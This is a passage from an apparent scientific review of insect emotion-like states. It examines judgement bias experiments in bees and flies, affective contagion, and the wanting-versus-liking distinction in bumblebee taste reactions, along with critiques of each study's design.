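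Uncontrollable stress also has lasting effects. Yang and colleagues put pairs of flies in heated chambers. One fly could turn off the heat in both chambers by walking, but its partner had no control. The partners later walked more slowly, paused more and escaped less effectively. Both flies received the same heat, so the amount of punishment alone cannot explain the difference. Batsching and colleagues found a similar effect with electric shocks, but it did not extend to courtship or to walking in an open space, so it looks more like a change in one kind of behaviour than a general state.

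Flies exposed to prolonged vibration walked less of their own accord, courted less and responded less to sweet tastes. Antidepressant drugs restored these behaviours. The flies still moved normally in response to light, so general weakness is an unlikely explanation. Among the fly results, this is the best evidence of a negative state that affects several activities.

### How the judgement bias test works

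People who are anxious or depressed tend to interpret ambiguous information negatively. The judgement bias test looks for a similar tendency in animals, in three steps:

1. The experimenter trains the animal to expect a good outcome after one cue and a bad or less good outcome after another.
2. Some of the animals then experience a pleasant or stressful event, while the others serve as controls.
3. The experimenter presents cues that lie between the two trained cues, such as a blue-green after training with blue and green, and records whether the animal responds as it would to the good cue.

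Researchers call an animal "pessimistic" if it treats the intermediate cues as bad more often than controls do, and "optimistic" if it treats them as good more often. In *Shared feelings?*, Mendl (2026) explains why such a bias might be useful. An animal that has recently had bad experiences is probably in a place where more are likely, so it should be cautious when a cue is unclear. Researchers first used the test on rats in 2004 and have since used it in more than 200 animal studies.

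In the go/no-go version, the animal either responds to a cue or holds back, and the experimenter may also measure how quickly it responds. The result is hard to interpret because a hungry or excited animal might respond more readily whatever it expects. In the active-choice version, the animal learns one response for the good cue and a different one for the other cue. A tired animal may be slow to choose, but tiredness gives it no reason to prefer one response over the other.

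### Shaken honeybees

Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011), in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, used the go/no-go version. They harnessed honeybees and trained them with two mixtures of the same two odours. The 1:9 mixture came with sugar water, and the 9:1 mixture came with bitter quinine or, for some bees, weaker sugar water. After six trials with each mixture, bees tended to extend the proboscis to the first and withhold it from the second.

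The researchers then shook half of the bees for 60 seconds to imitate a predator, such as a honey badger, attacking the colony. Within five minutes they began testing all the bees with both trained mixtures and three intermediate ones, in random order and without food. The results came from 78 shaken bees and 69 controls.

Shaken bees responded less to the 9:1 mixture and to the intermediate mixture closest to it, 7:3. They responded normally to the mixture that predicted the better sugar (p = 0.71), so a general loss of appetite or smell does not explain the result. The result was similar whichever pair of outcomes the bees had learned (p = 0.89).

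However, the same pattern would appear if shaking alerted the bees and helped them tell the odours apart. They would respond less to the 9:1 mixture and its neighbour while still responding to the 1:9 mixture. A pessimistic bias should mainly affect the intermediate odours, but the effect was greatest for an odour that the bees had already learned about. Bateson and colleagues reply that the bees found the task difficult, and some controls still responded to the 9:1 mixture as if it predicted the better outcome. That mixture may therefore have remained somewhat ambiguous. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right.

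The researchers also paired the 1:9 mixture with the better outcome for every bee, which simplified the procedure. If shaking made bees dislike the odour that dominated the 9:1 mixture, the result would again look like pessimism. Bateson and colleagues had no particular reason to expect this, but swapping the mixtures for half of the bees would have ruled it out as an explanation.

In a separate group of bees, shaking reduced the dopamine concentration in the haemolymph, the insect equivalent of blood, from 8.4 to 4.3 micromolar. Octopamine and serotonin also fell, while the related chemical tyramine did not change significantly. These measurements confirm that shaking affects the bee's body, but they don't show what dopamine neurons in the brain were doing.

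Schlüns and colleagues later also found a bias in honeybees after shaking, which supports the earlier result. They found none after treatment for *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, so not every treatment that might stress a bee produces the bias.

Bateson and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent to accept pessimistic biases as evidence of anxiety in dogs and rats but not in honeybees. This is reasonable if the evidence is equally good in each species. But a sceptic could also be consistent by becoming less confident that the biases show anxiety in dogs and rats, particularly where the same alternative explanations apply.

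### An unexpected drop of sugar

In a 2016 study that Baciadonna and colleagues review, Solvi and colleagues extended the test to positive states. They trained 24 bumblebees in a small arena. On some trials, a cylinder under a card of one colour, on one side of the arena, contained 30% sugar solution. On others, a cylinder under a card of a different colour, on the opposite side, contained only water. The bees learned to enter the first cylinder quickly and avoid the second.

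Before the test, half the bees received a tiny drop of 60% sugar solution in the tunnel leading to the arena. They had never received sugar there before. These bees entered a cylinder with an intermediate colour and position sooner than controls did, but the difference was clear only for the cue exactly midway between the trained cues.

Solvi's group then checked whether sugar simply made the bees more active or more willing to explore. The sugar warmed the bees' bodies, which indicates a higher metabolic rate, but did not significantly change how fast they flew to a feeder (p = 0.81). In a test of another 24 bees, using cues that did not lie between the trained ones, bees given sugar chose no faster than controls.

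In another experiment, a soft device held each of 35 bumblebees for three seconds, as a crab spider might on a flower. Bees given a drop of sugar beforehand returned to foraging sooner (p = 0.0008). The researchers treated this as evidence that the state generalises, since it changed the response to a threat as well as to an ambiguous cue.

Both effects depended on dopamine. Bees given sugar and fluphenazine, which blocks dopamine receptors, took longer to return to foraging after the simulated attack than bees given sugar and a harmless solvent (p = 0.039). They behaved much like bees that had received no sugar. The drug had no comparable effect without the sugar, so it seems to have removed the sugar's benefit without making the attack worse. Fluphenazine also made bees slower to approach the middle cue after sugar. Drugs intended to block octopamine and serotonin receptors did not significantly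 delay the return to foraging.

Baracchi and colleagues suggest that appetitive motivation, a stronger drive to find food, might explain all these results. A bee that has just tasted rich sugar may accept a doubtful flower because it is keener to feed. The rise in body temperature supports their explanation, since foraging bees are warmer when they are more motivated. They also doubt that Solvi's group could have detected a difference in flight speed. A bee flying at the average speed of four to five metres per second would cross the 61-centimetre arena in less than a sixth of a second.

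Earlier evidence linked sugar rewards in bees to octopamine, so a central role for dopamine was surprising. According to Baracchi and colleagues, mianserin, the drug used to block octopamine, acts mainly on serotonin receptors. Its failure to change behaviour is therefore weak evidence against a role for octopamine.

*The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a 2025 review, replies that motivation is itself a mental state, so this explanation only replaces one emotion-related explanation with another. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a drive to feed could be an internal state without being broad enough to count as a mood. In Solvi's experiments, both main measures involved feeding: how soon the bee entered a cylinder that might contain sugar, and how soon it went back to foraging. A bee with a stronger drive to feed would do both sooner. To show that sugar's effect extends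 beyond feeding, an experiment would need to find that it also changes behaviour unrelated to food.

### Do rewards make bees accept more colours?

If sugar makes a bee generally less selective, the bee should accept more colours on both sides of the rewarded colour. The usual test cannot detect this, because it presents only colours between the trained ones. Therefore, in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) used six colours, A to F, running from green to blue. Bumblebees first learned that flowers of colour C contained sugar and flowers of colour F contained water. Half of them then received a drop of 50% sugar. All the bees next visited an array with four flowers of each colour, none with sugar, and the researchers recorded each bee's first 20 choices.

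On average, bees given the drop made about 1.6 more of these visits to D, which lies between the trained colours, than controls did (p = 0.041), but about 1.5 fewer visits to B, which lies on the other side of C (p = 0.058). If sugar had simply made the bees accept a wider range of colours, visits to B should have risen too. The drop had no significant effect on how soon the bees made their first choice.

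Strang and Muth instead propose that sugar reduces peak shift. In peak shift, which is common in animals that have learned to tell a good cue from a bad one, the animal responds most strongly to a cue slightly past the good one, on the side away from the bad one. One theory is that training creates attraction centred on the good cue and inhibition centred on the bad one, and that the animal's response depends on the difference between them. The table illustrates this with invented values, on the assumption that a bee divides 20 choices among the colours in proportion to attraction minus inhibition and ignores any colour for which the result is zero or less.

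| Colour | Attraction | Wide inhibition | Choices | Narrow inhibition | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 4.1 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 6.2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| C (sugar) | 10 | 3 | 5.4 | 1 | 5.3 |
| D | 9 | 5 | 3.1 | 2 | 4.1 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 1.2 |
| F (water) | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The bee chooses B most often when the inhibition is wide, although only C ever contained sugar. If the drop of sugar narrows the inhibition, the bee chooses D more and B less, as Strang and Muth observed. An experimenter who tested only the colours between C and F would see the increased choice of D and call the bee optimistic.

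To test this explanation, Strang and Muth removed the peak shift in two experiments. They trained 32 bees without any unrewarded colour, and another 32 with the sugar and water colours closer together. The drop of sugar did not change the bees' choices in either experiment.

These null results are less decisive than they seem. The p-values reported for the effect of the drop, 0.79 and 0.74, come from comparing the two groups' total visits, which the 20-choice limit kept nearly equal. The relevant test is whether the groups divided their visits among the colours differently. Strang and Muth removed the term for that difference from both analyses because it was not significant, but 16 bees per group may be too few to detect a small effect. Bees trained without an unrewarded colour learned poorly, and in the first experiment peak shift was weak even in controls, which visited B and C about equally.

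The study is good evidence against the idea that sugar just widens the range of colours a bee accepts. It doesn't exclude a more general drive to feed, because a bee that became keener on every colour by the same amount would still divide its 20 choices the same way. It also doesn't exclude an affect-like state. Strang and Muth accept that such a state might cause the change in the response curve, in which case peak shift would be part of how the state affects behaviour.

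### Stressed bumblebees that have to choose

Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, used the active-choice version to reduce these ambiguities. Each of 48 bumblebees saw a screen with a reward chamber on either side. For some bees, when the screen was blue, the left chamber contained 50% sugar and the right one water. When it was green, the right chamber contained 30% sugar and the left one water. The colours and sides varied among bees. A bee went on to the test once it had chosen correctly in at least 80% of its last 20 training trials.

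The researchers divided the bees into three groups of 16. Before each test, they shook the bees in one group for 60 seconds, trapped those in another under a sponge for three seconds, and left the third group undisturbed. Each bee then saw the two trained colours and three intermediate ones, with only water in both chambers. Between tests, it made ordinary trips with the usual rewards.

Stressed bees were less likely than controls to enter the chamber where they had found the richer sugar (p < 0.01 for shaking, p = 0.026 for trapping). The curves that Procenko and colleagues fitted to the data give the following probabilities of choosing that chamber.

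| Colour on the screen | Undisturbed | Shaken | Trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the 50% colour | 92% | 73% | 77% |
| Midway | 66% | 31% | 36% |
| Near the 30% colour | 25% | 7% | 9% |

Every bee made a choice in every test, and all chose correctly when they saw a trained colour, so stress hadn't made them forget the task or lose interest in it. In a separate experiment with 36 bees, shaking and trapping did not significantly change how fast they drank 50% sugar (p = 0.42).

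The fitted curve also makes it possible to separate a bias from a change in discrimination. If C is the colour's position on a scale from 1 (the 50% colour) to 5 (the 30% colour), the probability of choosing the high-reward chamber is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(B − C)/σ))

Here σ is the noise in the bee's judgement, and B is the boundary at which the bee is equally likely to choose either chamber. Sharper discrimination would reduce σ, making the curve steeper, while a bias would move B. In the best model, σ was 0.56 for all three groups, but B was 3.38 in undisturbed bees, 2.55 in shaken bees and 2.68 in trapped bees. Sharper discrimination, the alternative explanation of the honeybee result, therefore doesn't fit these bumblebees.

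An undisturbed bee has a good reason to set its boundary above 3, the midpoint, because guessing "50% sugar" offers the larger reward when it cannot tell which situation it is in. In stressed bees, the boundary fell below 3. If stress had only made them indifferent between the two sugar solutions, the boundary would have returned to 3, so Procenko and colleagues conclude that stressed bees act as if a high reward is less likely.

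Procenko and colleagues call the size of this shift surprising, however. For shaken bees, the model implies an estimated probability of a high reward of only 6%, or 18% if stress had also made the two solutions equally attractive, yet the bees had found high rewards on half of their training trips. Stressed bees might instead come to prefer the weaker sugar. Procenko and colleagues consider this implausible, but the drinking test could not check it because it offered only 50% sugar.

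The experimenter knew which bees had been stressed, which could have influenced their handling or scoring. This is a weakness, though entering a chamber is a fairly clear action, and the researchers had preregistered their hypothesis and main analyses.

Trapped bees chose faster than controls (p = 0.029), but more pessimistically. They might have looked optimistic in a test that measured only speed. This weakens the original evidence from sugar, because Solvi's group inferred optimism from faster responses.

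In an active-choice test, Deakin and colleagues trained fruit flies to associate one odour with sugar and another with a mild shock. After brief shaking, the flies were less likely to approach an equal mixture of the two odours. But shaking may have just reduced the appeal of sugar, since the flies also tended to approach the sugar odour less, though not significantly. The researchers also tested the flies in groups, so one fly's choice could have influenced another's. Baciadonna and colleagues found no other judgement bias study in flies.

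### A positive state that passes between bees

Bumblebees can also show a positive bias after meeting another bee that has received sugar, as Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees* (2025). Bees learned that artificial flowers of one colour contained sugar and those of another contained water. Before the test, some bees drank an unexpected drop of sugar, while others spent 30 seconds with a bee that had drunk one. Mendl describes the results, with 24 bees in each group:

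| Experience before the test | Faster visit to the middle colour? |
|---|---|
| Drank sugar | Yes |
| Received nothing | No |
| Met a bee that had drunk sugar | Yes |
| Met a bee that had not | No |
| Saw a rewarded bee through a long transparent partition | Yes |
| Saw a rewarded bee through a short transparent partition | No |
| Met a rewarded bee in the dark | No |

The failure in the dark suggests that touch and smell are not enough, and the success with the long partition suggests that sight may be. The failure with the short partition is puzzling, because the bees could see each other there too. Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that bees must see each other up close and that the long partition kept them nearer together. Mendl points out that they could test this by measuring how much time the bees spent close together in each condition.

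An active-choice experiment with 48 bees per group also found an optimistic bias. Mendl reports that these bees had drunk the sugar themselves, but the groups are labeled "social control" and "social reward" in the published data, which means the bees had met another bee. If the labels are right, the experiment supports contagion directly, but it doesn't show that drinking sugar biases a bee's own active choices.

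Fei Peng, one of the researchers, told the science news site New Atlas that the behaviour indicates a change in affect, not arousal or social copying. Copying is unlikely because the observing bee did not see the other bee choose a flower, and arousal alone does not easily explain the active-choice result. But the observer might have learned from the recently fed bee's behaviour that good food was nearby. Bees forage more when rich sugar arrives in the colony, and an observer that expected more food would treat an unclear colour as promising, even if it had not entered a state that affects anything besides foraging.

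### Trade-offs between heat and sugar

An animal that can weigh harm against reward might be representing both on a common scale of good and bad. In a 2022 experiment, Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55°C, each kind marked by a different colour. The bees avoided the heated feeders when the unheated ones held a strong sugar solution, but used them more when that solution was weaker. They relied on the learned colours to choose, so the trade-off involved their brains and not only heat sensors in their bodies.

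A critique argued that the researchers had used the wrong statistical model. In *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2026) reply that they used the right model but misreported its output, and that the corrected output strengthens the original finding.

A simple calculation could produce such a trade-off without any lasting state. Suppose a bee values each feeder by its sugar concentration and subtracts 15 points for heat. A heated feeder with 40% sugar scores 25, so the bee prefers it to an unheated feeder with 20% sugar but not to one with 30%. The fly's mushroom body combines approach and avoidance in a similar way.

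The philosophers Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch argue that how strongly a trade-off indicates pain depends on the kind of trade-off and the neural mechanism behind it. Some very simple animals also make trade-offs, so the behaviour alone is weak evidence. The bumblebee result is somewhat stronger because the bees relied on learned colours, which means they were weighing outcomes they predicted as well as heat they could already feel. It suggests that bees can compare good and bad outcomes, but not that the heat put them in a state that lasted or affected other decisions.

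### Did a reward or an error cause the state?

The change in stressed bumblebees' choices is the hardest of these results to explain without an affect-like state. The positive bias is probably also real, since three studies found some version of it, but it may be specific to foraging. Even if both results reflect affect-like states, that would not show that prediction errors cause those states.

Solvi's group correctly described the drop of sugar as unexpected, but their experiment compared bees that received it with bees that neither expected nor received one. In both groups, the reward equals the prediction error. Separating the two would require bees that had learned to expect the drop, as in the second and third rows of this table.

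| On earlier trips | Before the test | Reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | Drop | 1 | 1 |
| Always a drop | Drop | 1 | About 0 |
| Always a drop | No drop | 0 | About −1 |
| No drop | No drop | 0 | 0 |

If the reward itself causes optimism, bees in the first two rows should be equally optimistic. If the error causes it, bees that expected the drop and received it should behave like the controls in the last row, and bees that expected it but did not receive it should become pessimistic. None of the judgement bias studies described here included the two middle groups.

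The stress experiments have the same limitation, because the bees had no reason to expect shaking or trapping the first time. Procenko and colleagues stressed each bee before all five tests, so its expectation of stress might have grown and the error might have shrunk. If the error caused the bias, the bias should then have weakened in later tests. But their models did not include test order, and each bee made four ordinary trips between tests, which would have kept the stress fairly unexpected.

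Two other results show that an insect's behavior depends on more than the amount of reward or punishment it receives. Observer bees became optimistic without drinking any sugar, and flies that could not control the heat became less active than flies that received the same heat but could turn it off. The temporal-difference rule could explain the first result if the sight of a fed bee predicts sugar, since a rise in predicted reward produces a positive error before any reward arrives. But a state that tracked only how much reward the bee expects would rise at the same moment. The two groups of flies differed in their control over the heat, but nobody measured what they predicted.

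The effect of fluphenazine also does not show whether the bees' state depends on rewards or on prediction errors, because dopamine could carry either signal. Eldar's proposal that mood is a running average of prediction errors does not settle the question, since a running average of rewards would lead to the same prediction for Solvi's bees. In Gibson's model of the fly, the state builds up with each shadow, whether or not the fly expected it.

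## Does the chemistry of learning also produce liking?

A bumblebee that goes back to foraging sooner after a drop of sugar may have enjoyed the sugar, or the taste may only have made it more motivated to feed. Researchers who study reward in mammals distinguish liking, the positive evaluation of something as the animal consumes it, from wanting, the motivation to obtain it. In rats, liking and wanting depend on partly different chemicals, and dopamine is mainly responsible for wanting. A 2026 study found signs of the same division in bumblebees. This matters for error theories of valence because insects learn about reward through dopamine and octopamine. If these chemicals don't also produce liking, an error signal that they carry can explain only part of functional pleasantness.

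### Wanting and liking in rats

Experimenters can measure wanting by how hard an animal works for food. The amount it eats is a poor measure of liking, since a hungry animal may eat food it barely likes. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge instead measures liking from facial reactions to tastes. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* traces the method to Steiner's descriptions, in the early 1970s, of human infants tasting different solutions. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted it for rats by running the solution into the mouth through a small tube, so that a rat tastes the solution whether or not it would have sought it out.

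Rats given sucrose stick out their tongues and lick their paws. Bitter quinine makes them gape, rub their chins and wash their faces. With water, they mostly make small mouth movements or let the liquid drip out. Chimpanzees, horses and human infants share many of these reactions.

In 1989, Berridge and colleagues tested rats after destroying most of their dopamine neurons with a toxin. Such rats don't seek food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but the tested rats' faces reacted to sweet and bitter tastes much as before. Conversely, mice with a mutation that leaves more dopamine between their neurons run to a sweet reward more readily than normal mice, but they don't show more liking reactions to sugar.

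Other chemicals do increase liking if they reach the right part of the brain. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes experiments in which researchers injected 0.2 microlitres of a drug into each side of a region at the base of a rat's forebrain. About 25 minutes later, they ran a 1% sugar solution into the rat's mouth for a minute and filmed its reactions. The peptide orexin, the sedative muscimol and a drug that activates opioid receptors each increased liking reactions when injected into a small zone within the region. The researchers call this zone a hotspot.

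Berridge usually puts "liking" in quotation marks, because the reactions reveal an evaluation that need not be conscious. They are evidence about functional valence.

### Dopamine in foraging honeybees

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for a wanting system in honeybees by measuring dopamine in foragers' brains (*Food wanting is mediated by transient activation of dopaminergic signaling*). The Scientist reported that dopamine was high while the bees searched for food and fell once they had eaten. It rose again when they returned to the hive and did the dance that tells other foragers where the food is. Drugs that block dopamine signals reduced foraging.

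If dopamine produced the pleasure of eating, its level should be highest at the food. The fall after eating fits wanting better, since a full bee has less reason to seek sugar. But it also fits a temporal-difference error, which in an experienced forager would be positive at the first sign of sugar and about zero when the bee drinks it as expected. Wanting and predicted reward are both high when food is expected but not yet in the mouth, so timing alone cannot distinguish them. Errors also last only moments, whereas the honeybee measurements compared whole stages of a foraging trip.

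The result is still somewhat provisional. In a published comment, Barron, Fahrbach and colleagues (2023) called the claim exciting but raised concerns about how the group had measured these chemicals and manipulated their receptors. They wanted these concerns addressed before other researchers accepted the interpretation. Even if the interpretation is right, a link between dopamine and wanting doesn't show that liking depends on something else. To show that, researchers would have to measure liking separately.

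Without such a measure, researchers can easily describe a change in dopamine as a change in pleasure. In *An inhibitory signal associated with danger reduces honeybee dopamine levels*, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied the stop signal, which honeybees give to nestmates after meeting danger at a food source. Bees that received the signal had less dopamine, and bees given extra dopamine fed and danced for longer. Dong and colleagues conclude in the paper's highlights that a stop signal can lower "the hedonic value of food". But time spent feeding may reflect wanting, so the signal could make a bee less eager for the food without making the food less pleasant.

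In a more recent example, honeybees preferred food containing the insecticide thiamethoxam, although they could hardly smell it. Li (2026), in *吃了杀虫剂噻虫嗪，蜜蜂竟然感到“快乐”*, reports that brain dopamine was higher in bees eating the contaminated food than in controls, but that the difference was no longer significant ten minutes after they stopped. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors reduced the preference. The headline describes the bees as "happy", but the experiment measured what they chose to eat. Dopamine might have taught them to return to the food, or made them want it, without changing how much they liked it.

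### A liking reaction in bumblebees

Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bumblebees' orofacial reactions to tastes provide evidence for affective evaluation*, looked for an insect counterpart of the rat's facial reactions. A bumblebee has a stiff face but very mobile mouthparts, including the glossa, a long tongue for drinking nectar. The researchers offered drops of plain, sweet, salty and bitter water to buff-tailed bumblebees from 18 colonies and filmed the bees with high-speed cameras.

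Andrew Barron, one of the researchers, describes the reactions in *Bees 'facial expressions' may be a sign of their inner lives* (2026). After a bee finished a drop of sugar water and the pipette was gone, the bee kept extending its tongue into the air and retracting it. When it tasted salty water, it backed away, shook its head and wiped its tongue. Bees rejected bitter quinine in a similar way. Vazquez (2026) reports in *¿Los insectos tienen emociones?* that stronger sugar solutions led to more tongue movements than weaker ones.

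These movements could be fixed reflexes, one for sugar and one for salt. To check, the researchers briefly warmed bees to 40°C, which dehydrated them, and then offered dilute salty water. The bees drank it thirstily and made the tongue movements that normally follow sugar. The same solution therefore produced opposite reactions depending on what the bee's body needed. Similarly, rats short of sodium show liking reactions to strong salt solutions that they would otherwise reject.

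Dehydration changed both wanting and liking, so it doesn't show that they are separate. The researchers also made sugar less appealing in three other ways, according to Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make 'Yum' And 'Eww' Faces, Study Finds* (2026). They added salt to the sugar, tested bees that were nearly full, and offered weak sugar straight after rich sugar. The bees almost always drank but rarely made the tongue movements afterwards, so drinking and the later reaction can be separated even without drugs.

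### What the drugs changed

In the final tests, the researchers changed the bees' chemistry by dabbing dopamine, octopamine or anandamide onto the thorax, the middle part of the body. Anandamide is an endocannabinoid, a molecule that mammals make and that acts on the same receptors as the active ingredient of cannabis. In rats, injecting it into a hotspot in the forebrain roughly doubles liking reactions to sugar.

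| Treatment | Eagerness for sugar | Tongue movements after drinking sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Increased | Not increased |
| Octopamine | Increased | Not increased |
| Anandamide | Not increased | Increased |

Either half of this result would be weak evidence on its own. If only dopamine and octopamine had been tested, the tongue movements might have failed to increase because they were already at their maximum frequency, or because they are a less sensitive measure than eagerness. Both explanations are unlikely because anandamide did increase the tongue movements. Similarly, dopamine increased eagerness, so eagerness had room to rise when the bees received anandamide.

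Accounts of the anandamide result differ slightly. Barron writes that treated bees were not more reactive to sugar, whereas Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to 'Lick Their Lips' After Sweet Treats* reports that they became less motivated to consume it. Either way, the effect is more selective than in rats, where anandamide in the hotspot also increases eating.

The results also argue against two simpler explanations of the tongue movements. Bees might extend their tongues after drinking to search for more, but dopamine and octopamine increased their eagerness without increasing the movements. Bees might also be cleaning off sticky residue, and stronger sugar would leave more of it. But nearly full bees rarely made the movements after drinking sugar, and dehydrated bees made them after drinking salty water.

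The reaction also doesn't simply measure how strongly a bee tastes sugar. Muth, Breslow and Leonard (2022), in *Octopamine affects gustatory responsiveness and associative learning performance in bumble bees*, found that octopamine lowers the concentration of sugar at which bumblebees respond. If it did this by making sugar taste sweeter, Zhou's bees should have moved their tongues more, as they did for stronger sugar, but they didn't. Muth and colleagues also found that octopamine seemed to improve learning. So octopamine, which probably carries the bee's teaching signal for sugar, may improve learning without increasing the best available measure of liking.

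### Does the reaction measure pleasure?

Wang (2026) reports in *蜜蜂拥有内心世界* that the philosopher Jonathan Birch regards the study as the first to separate wanting from liking in bees. In the same article, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs accepts that bees evaluate tastes flexibly, but not that the experiments show pleasure in the human sense. Emotion and its expression can occur separately, as when an actor feigns an emotion or a person with a paralysed face feels one.

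Grill and Norgren found that rats still accepted sugar and rejected quinine with the usual mouth movements after surgery had disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes the rhythmic tongue movements as reflexive but also uses them to measure liking. Both can be right if the brainstem produces the movements and the forebrain of an intact rat adjusts them according to the value of the taste. The evidence that the rat is evaluating the taste then comes from how the movements change with hunger, thirst and chemistry, not from the movements alone.

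Barron says the reactions gave "a read of her subjective inner physiological state". "Subjective" here means that the reaction depends on the individual bee's condition as well as the liquid. A bee can have a subjective state in this sense without feeling anything, and Barron accepts that the study does not establish that bees feel liking or disliking.

Unlike a rat, a bee also has to drink voluntarily before researchers can observe its reaction. A rat receives the solution through a tube, so researchers can test even one that has lost all interest in food. If a treatment makes some bees refuse the drop, researchers see liking reactions only from the bees that still wanted it. This is probably a small problem where nearly all the bees drank, but it would make the rat experiment with destroyed dopamine neurons hard to copy in bees.

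The comparison still lacks an experiment that blocks dopamine. Adding dopamine does not increase the reaction, but a normal amount might still be necessary for it. Crickets still drank, and flies still ate, when researchers had blocked the signals they need for learning, but neither behaviour measures liking. A bee that was given a dopamine blocker and still made its usual tongue movements after drinking sugar would be much better evidence.

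### Blunt drugs and a missing receptor

In rats, the same drug can increase liking in one part of a brain region but not in the next, whereas a chemical applied to a bee's thorax spreads through the haemolymph and may affect the brain, muscles, gut and taste organs at once. *Behavioral roles of biogenic amines in bumble bee males* reports that injected octopamine and the octopamine blocker epinastine had opposite effects on walking and flight. A bee treated with octopamine might therefore seem keener on sugar because it is generally more active. Dopamine had no such effect in those males, so its effect on eagerness is harder to explain by general activity, at least if females of another bumblebee species respond as these males did.

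Applying drugs to the thorax also doesn't reproduce the timing of dopamine release during learning. In the mushroom body, dopamine produces learning when it arrives in a particular compartment within seconds of a smell. Dopamine applied to the thorax probably raises the level everywhere, and for much longer. Zhou's results therefore separate the chemicals of learning from the reaction, but they don't directly test the effect of a brief pulse of dopamine just as sugar touches the tongue.

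Another difficulty with the anandamide result is that insects seem to lack the receptors through which anandamide affects mammals. In 2001, John McPartland and colleagues looked for cannabinoid receptors in tissue from five insect species, including honeybees and fruit flies, and found none. They also found no matching gene in the fruit fly genome, and suggested that insects had lost the receptors because they make little or no anandamide. Asian Scientist cites more recent evidence that honeybees do make anandamide, from components of their diet. This makes it more plausible that bees have some way of responding to the molecule, but doesn't show what that mechanism is.

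Anandamide might act on another kind of receptor, perhaps one related to TRPV1, an ion channel it opens in mammals. It might also change how strongly an animal senses food. In *The conserved endocannabinoid anandamide modulates olfactory sensitivity to induce hedonic feeding*, Levichev, Faumont and colleagues (2023) found that anandamide shifts the feeding of the nematode worm *C. elegans* towards richer food by changing how sensitive its smell neurons are. The worm does, however, have a receptor related to mammalian cannabinoid receptors. If anandamide similarly made sugar taste stronger to a bee, the extra tongue movements would reflect a change in taste rather than in a separate liking system.

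However, a stronger taste should also have made the bees more eager, and anandamide did not. The sensory explanation would work only if the drug also suppressed eagerness. Researchers could settle the matter by reducing the activity of candidate receptor genes in adult bees, as they did for octopamine and dopamine receptors in crickets, and seeing which reduction stops anandamide from increasing the reaction. Until someone finds the receptor, the similarity to mammals is limited to behaviour and the effect of one molecule, and the mechanism may be quite different.

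### Where liking could fit in a learning rule

An error theorist can accept all of this and still give liking a role in learning. The Rescorla-Wagner error is r − V, the outcome received minus the outcome predicted, and something in the animal has to supply r. Taste alone can't determine r, because salty water is bad for a normal bee and good for a dehydrated one. Liking might therefore correspond to r, while dopamine or octopamine carries the error.

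Suppose a smell always precedes the same drop of sugar, the learning rate is 0.5, and the sugar has a value of 1 for an untreated bee. Suppose also that anandamide raises this value to 1.5.

| Trial | Value, untreated | Error, untreated | Value, anandamide | Error, anandamide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 |

If the tongue movements track the value, they should stay as frequent on the third trial as on the first, but if they track the error, they should become rarer as the smell comes to predict the sugar. Based on the table, bees given anandamide should also learn more about the smell, since their errors are larger on every trial. If they learned no more than other bees, the liking reaction would have no visible connection to the teaching signal.

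In one of Zhou's tests, bees that received weak sugar straight after rich sugar drank it but rarely moved their tongues. If the rich sugar had led them to expect a value of 1 and the weak sugar was worth 0.5, the value was still positive but the error was −0.5. This liking reaction therefore seems to follow the error more closely than the value. But the bees didn't usually shake their heads either, which one might expect them to do if a negative error were unpleasant. The rich sugar may also have briefly dulled their sense of taste, making the weak sugar taste weaker.

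So liking might still be an error signal, computed somewhere other than in dopamine and octopamine neurons. That would preserve the idea that pleasantness is a kind of comparison, but it would weaken the sufficiency claim. The claim relies on the signal that changes synapses, and the evidence that insects have such a signal comes from dopamine and octopamine. Nobody has shown that the signal behind the tongue movements changes any synapse. A defender of the claim could instead count wanting and liking as two kinds of evaluation, but would then have to say which of them the error signal is meant to explain.

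### Wanting, liking and the optimistic bees

The same question applies to the bumblebees that became optimistic after an unexpected drop of sugar. Solvi, Baciadonna and Chittka found in *Unexpected rewards induce dopamine-dependent positive emotion–like state changes in bumblebees* that the dopamine blocker fluphenazine removed the effect. If dopamine drives wanting and not liking, this result favours Baracchi and colleagues' view that the sugar mainly made the bees keener to feed.

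The fluphenazine result doesn't prove that the bias is only increased wanting. Liking the sugar might raise a bee's dopamine, which might then change how the bee treats an ambiguous colour, and fluphenazine would abolish the bias in that case too. Anandamide could help to tell the two accounts apart. If liking starts the process, bees given anandamide with a small drop of sugar should become more optimistic than bees given the sugar alone. If the bias is only increased wanting, anandamide should make no difference or even weaken the bias.

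Filming the tongue could also help explain why the stressed bumblebees studied by Procenko and colleagues made pessimistic choices. The study's drinking test could not rule out a change in how much the bees valued the two sugar solutions. Tongue movements normally increase with sugar concentration. If shaken bees still made more of them after 50% sugar than after 30%, they would still like the richer solution better, and their pessimistic choices would more likely be due to a lower expectation of getting it.

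## How small can a nervous system be and still have these parts?

The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn to associate a smell with hunger, and it keeps fleeing for more than a minute after a brief electric shock. A jellyfish without a central brain learns to avoid obstacles. Some ingredients of valence therefore need much less than an insect's brain, but researchers have looked for others in only a few animals.

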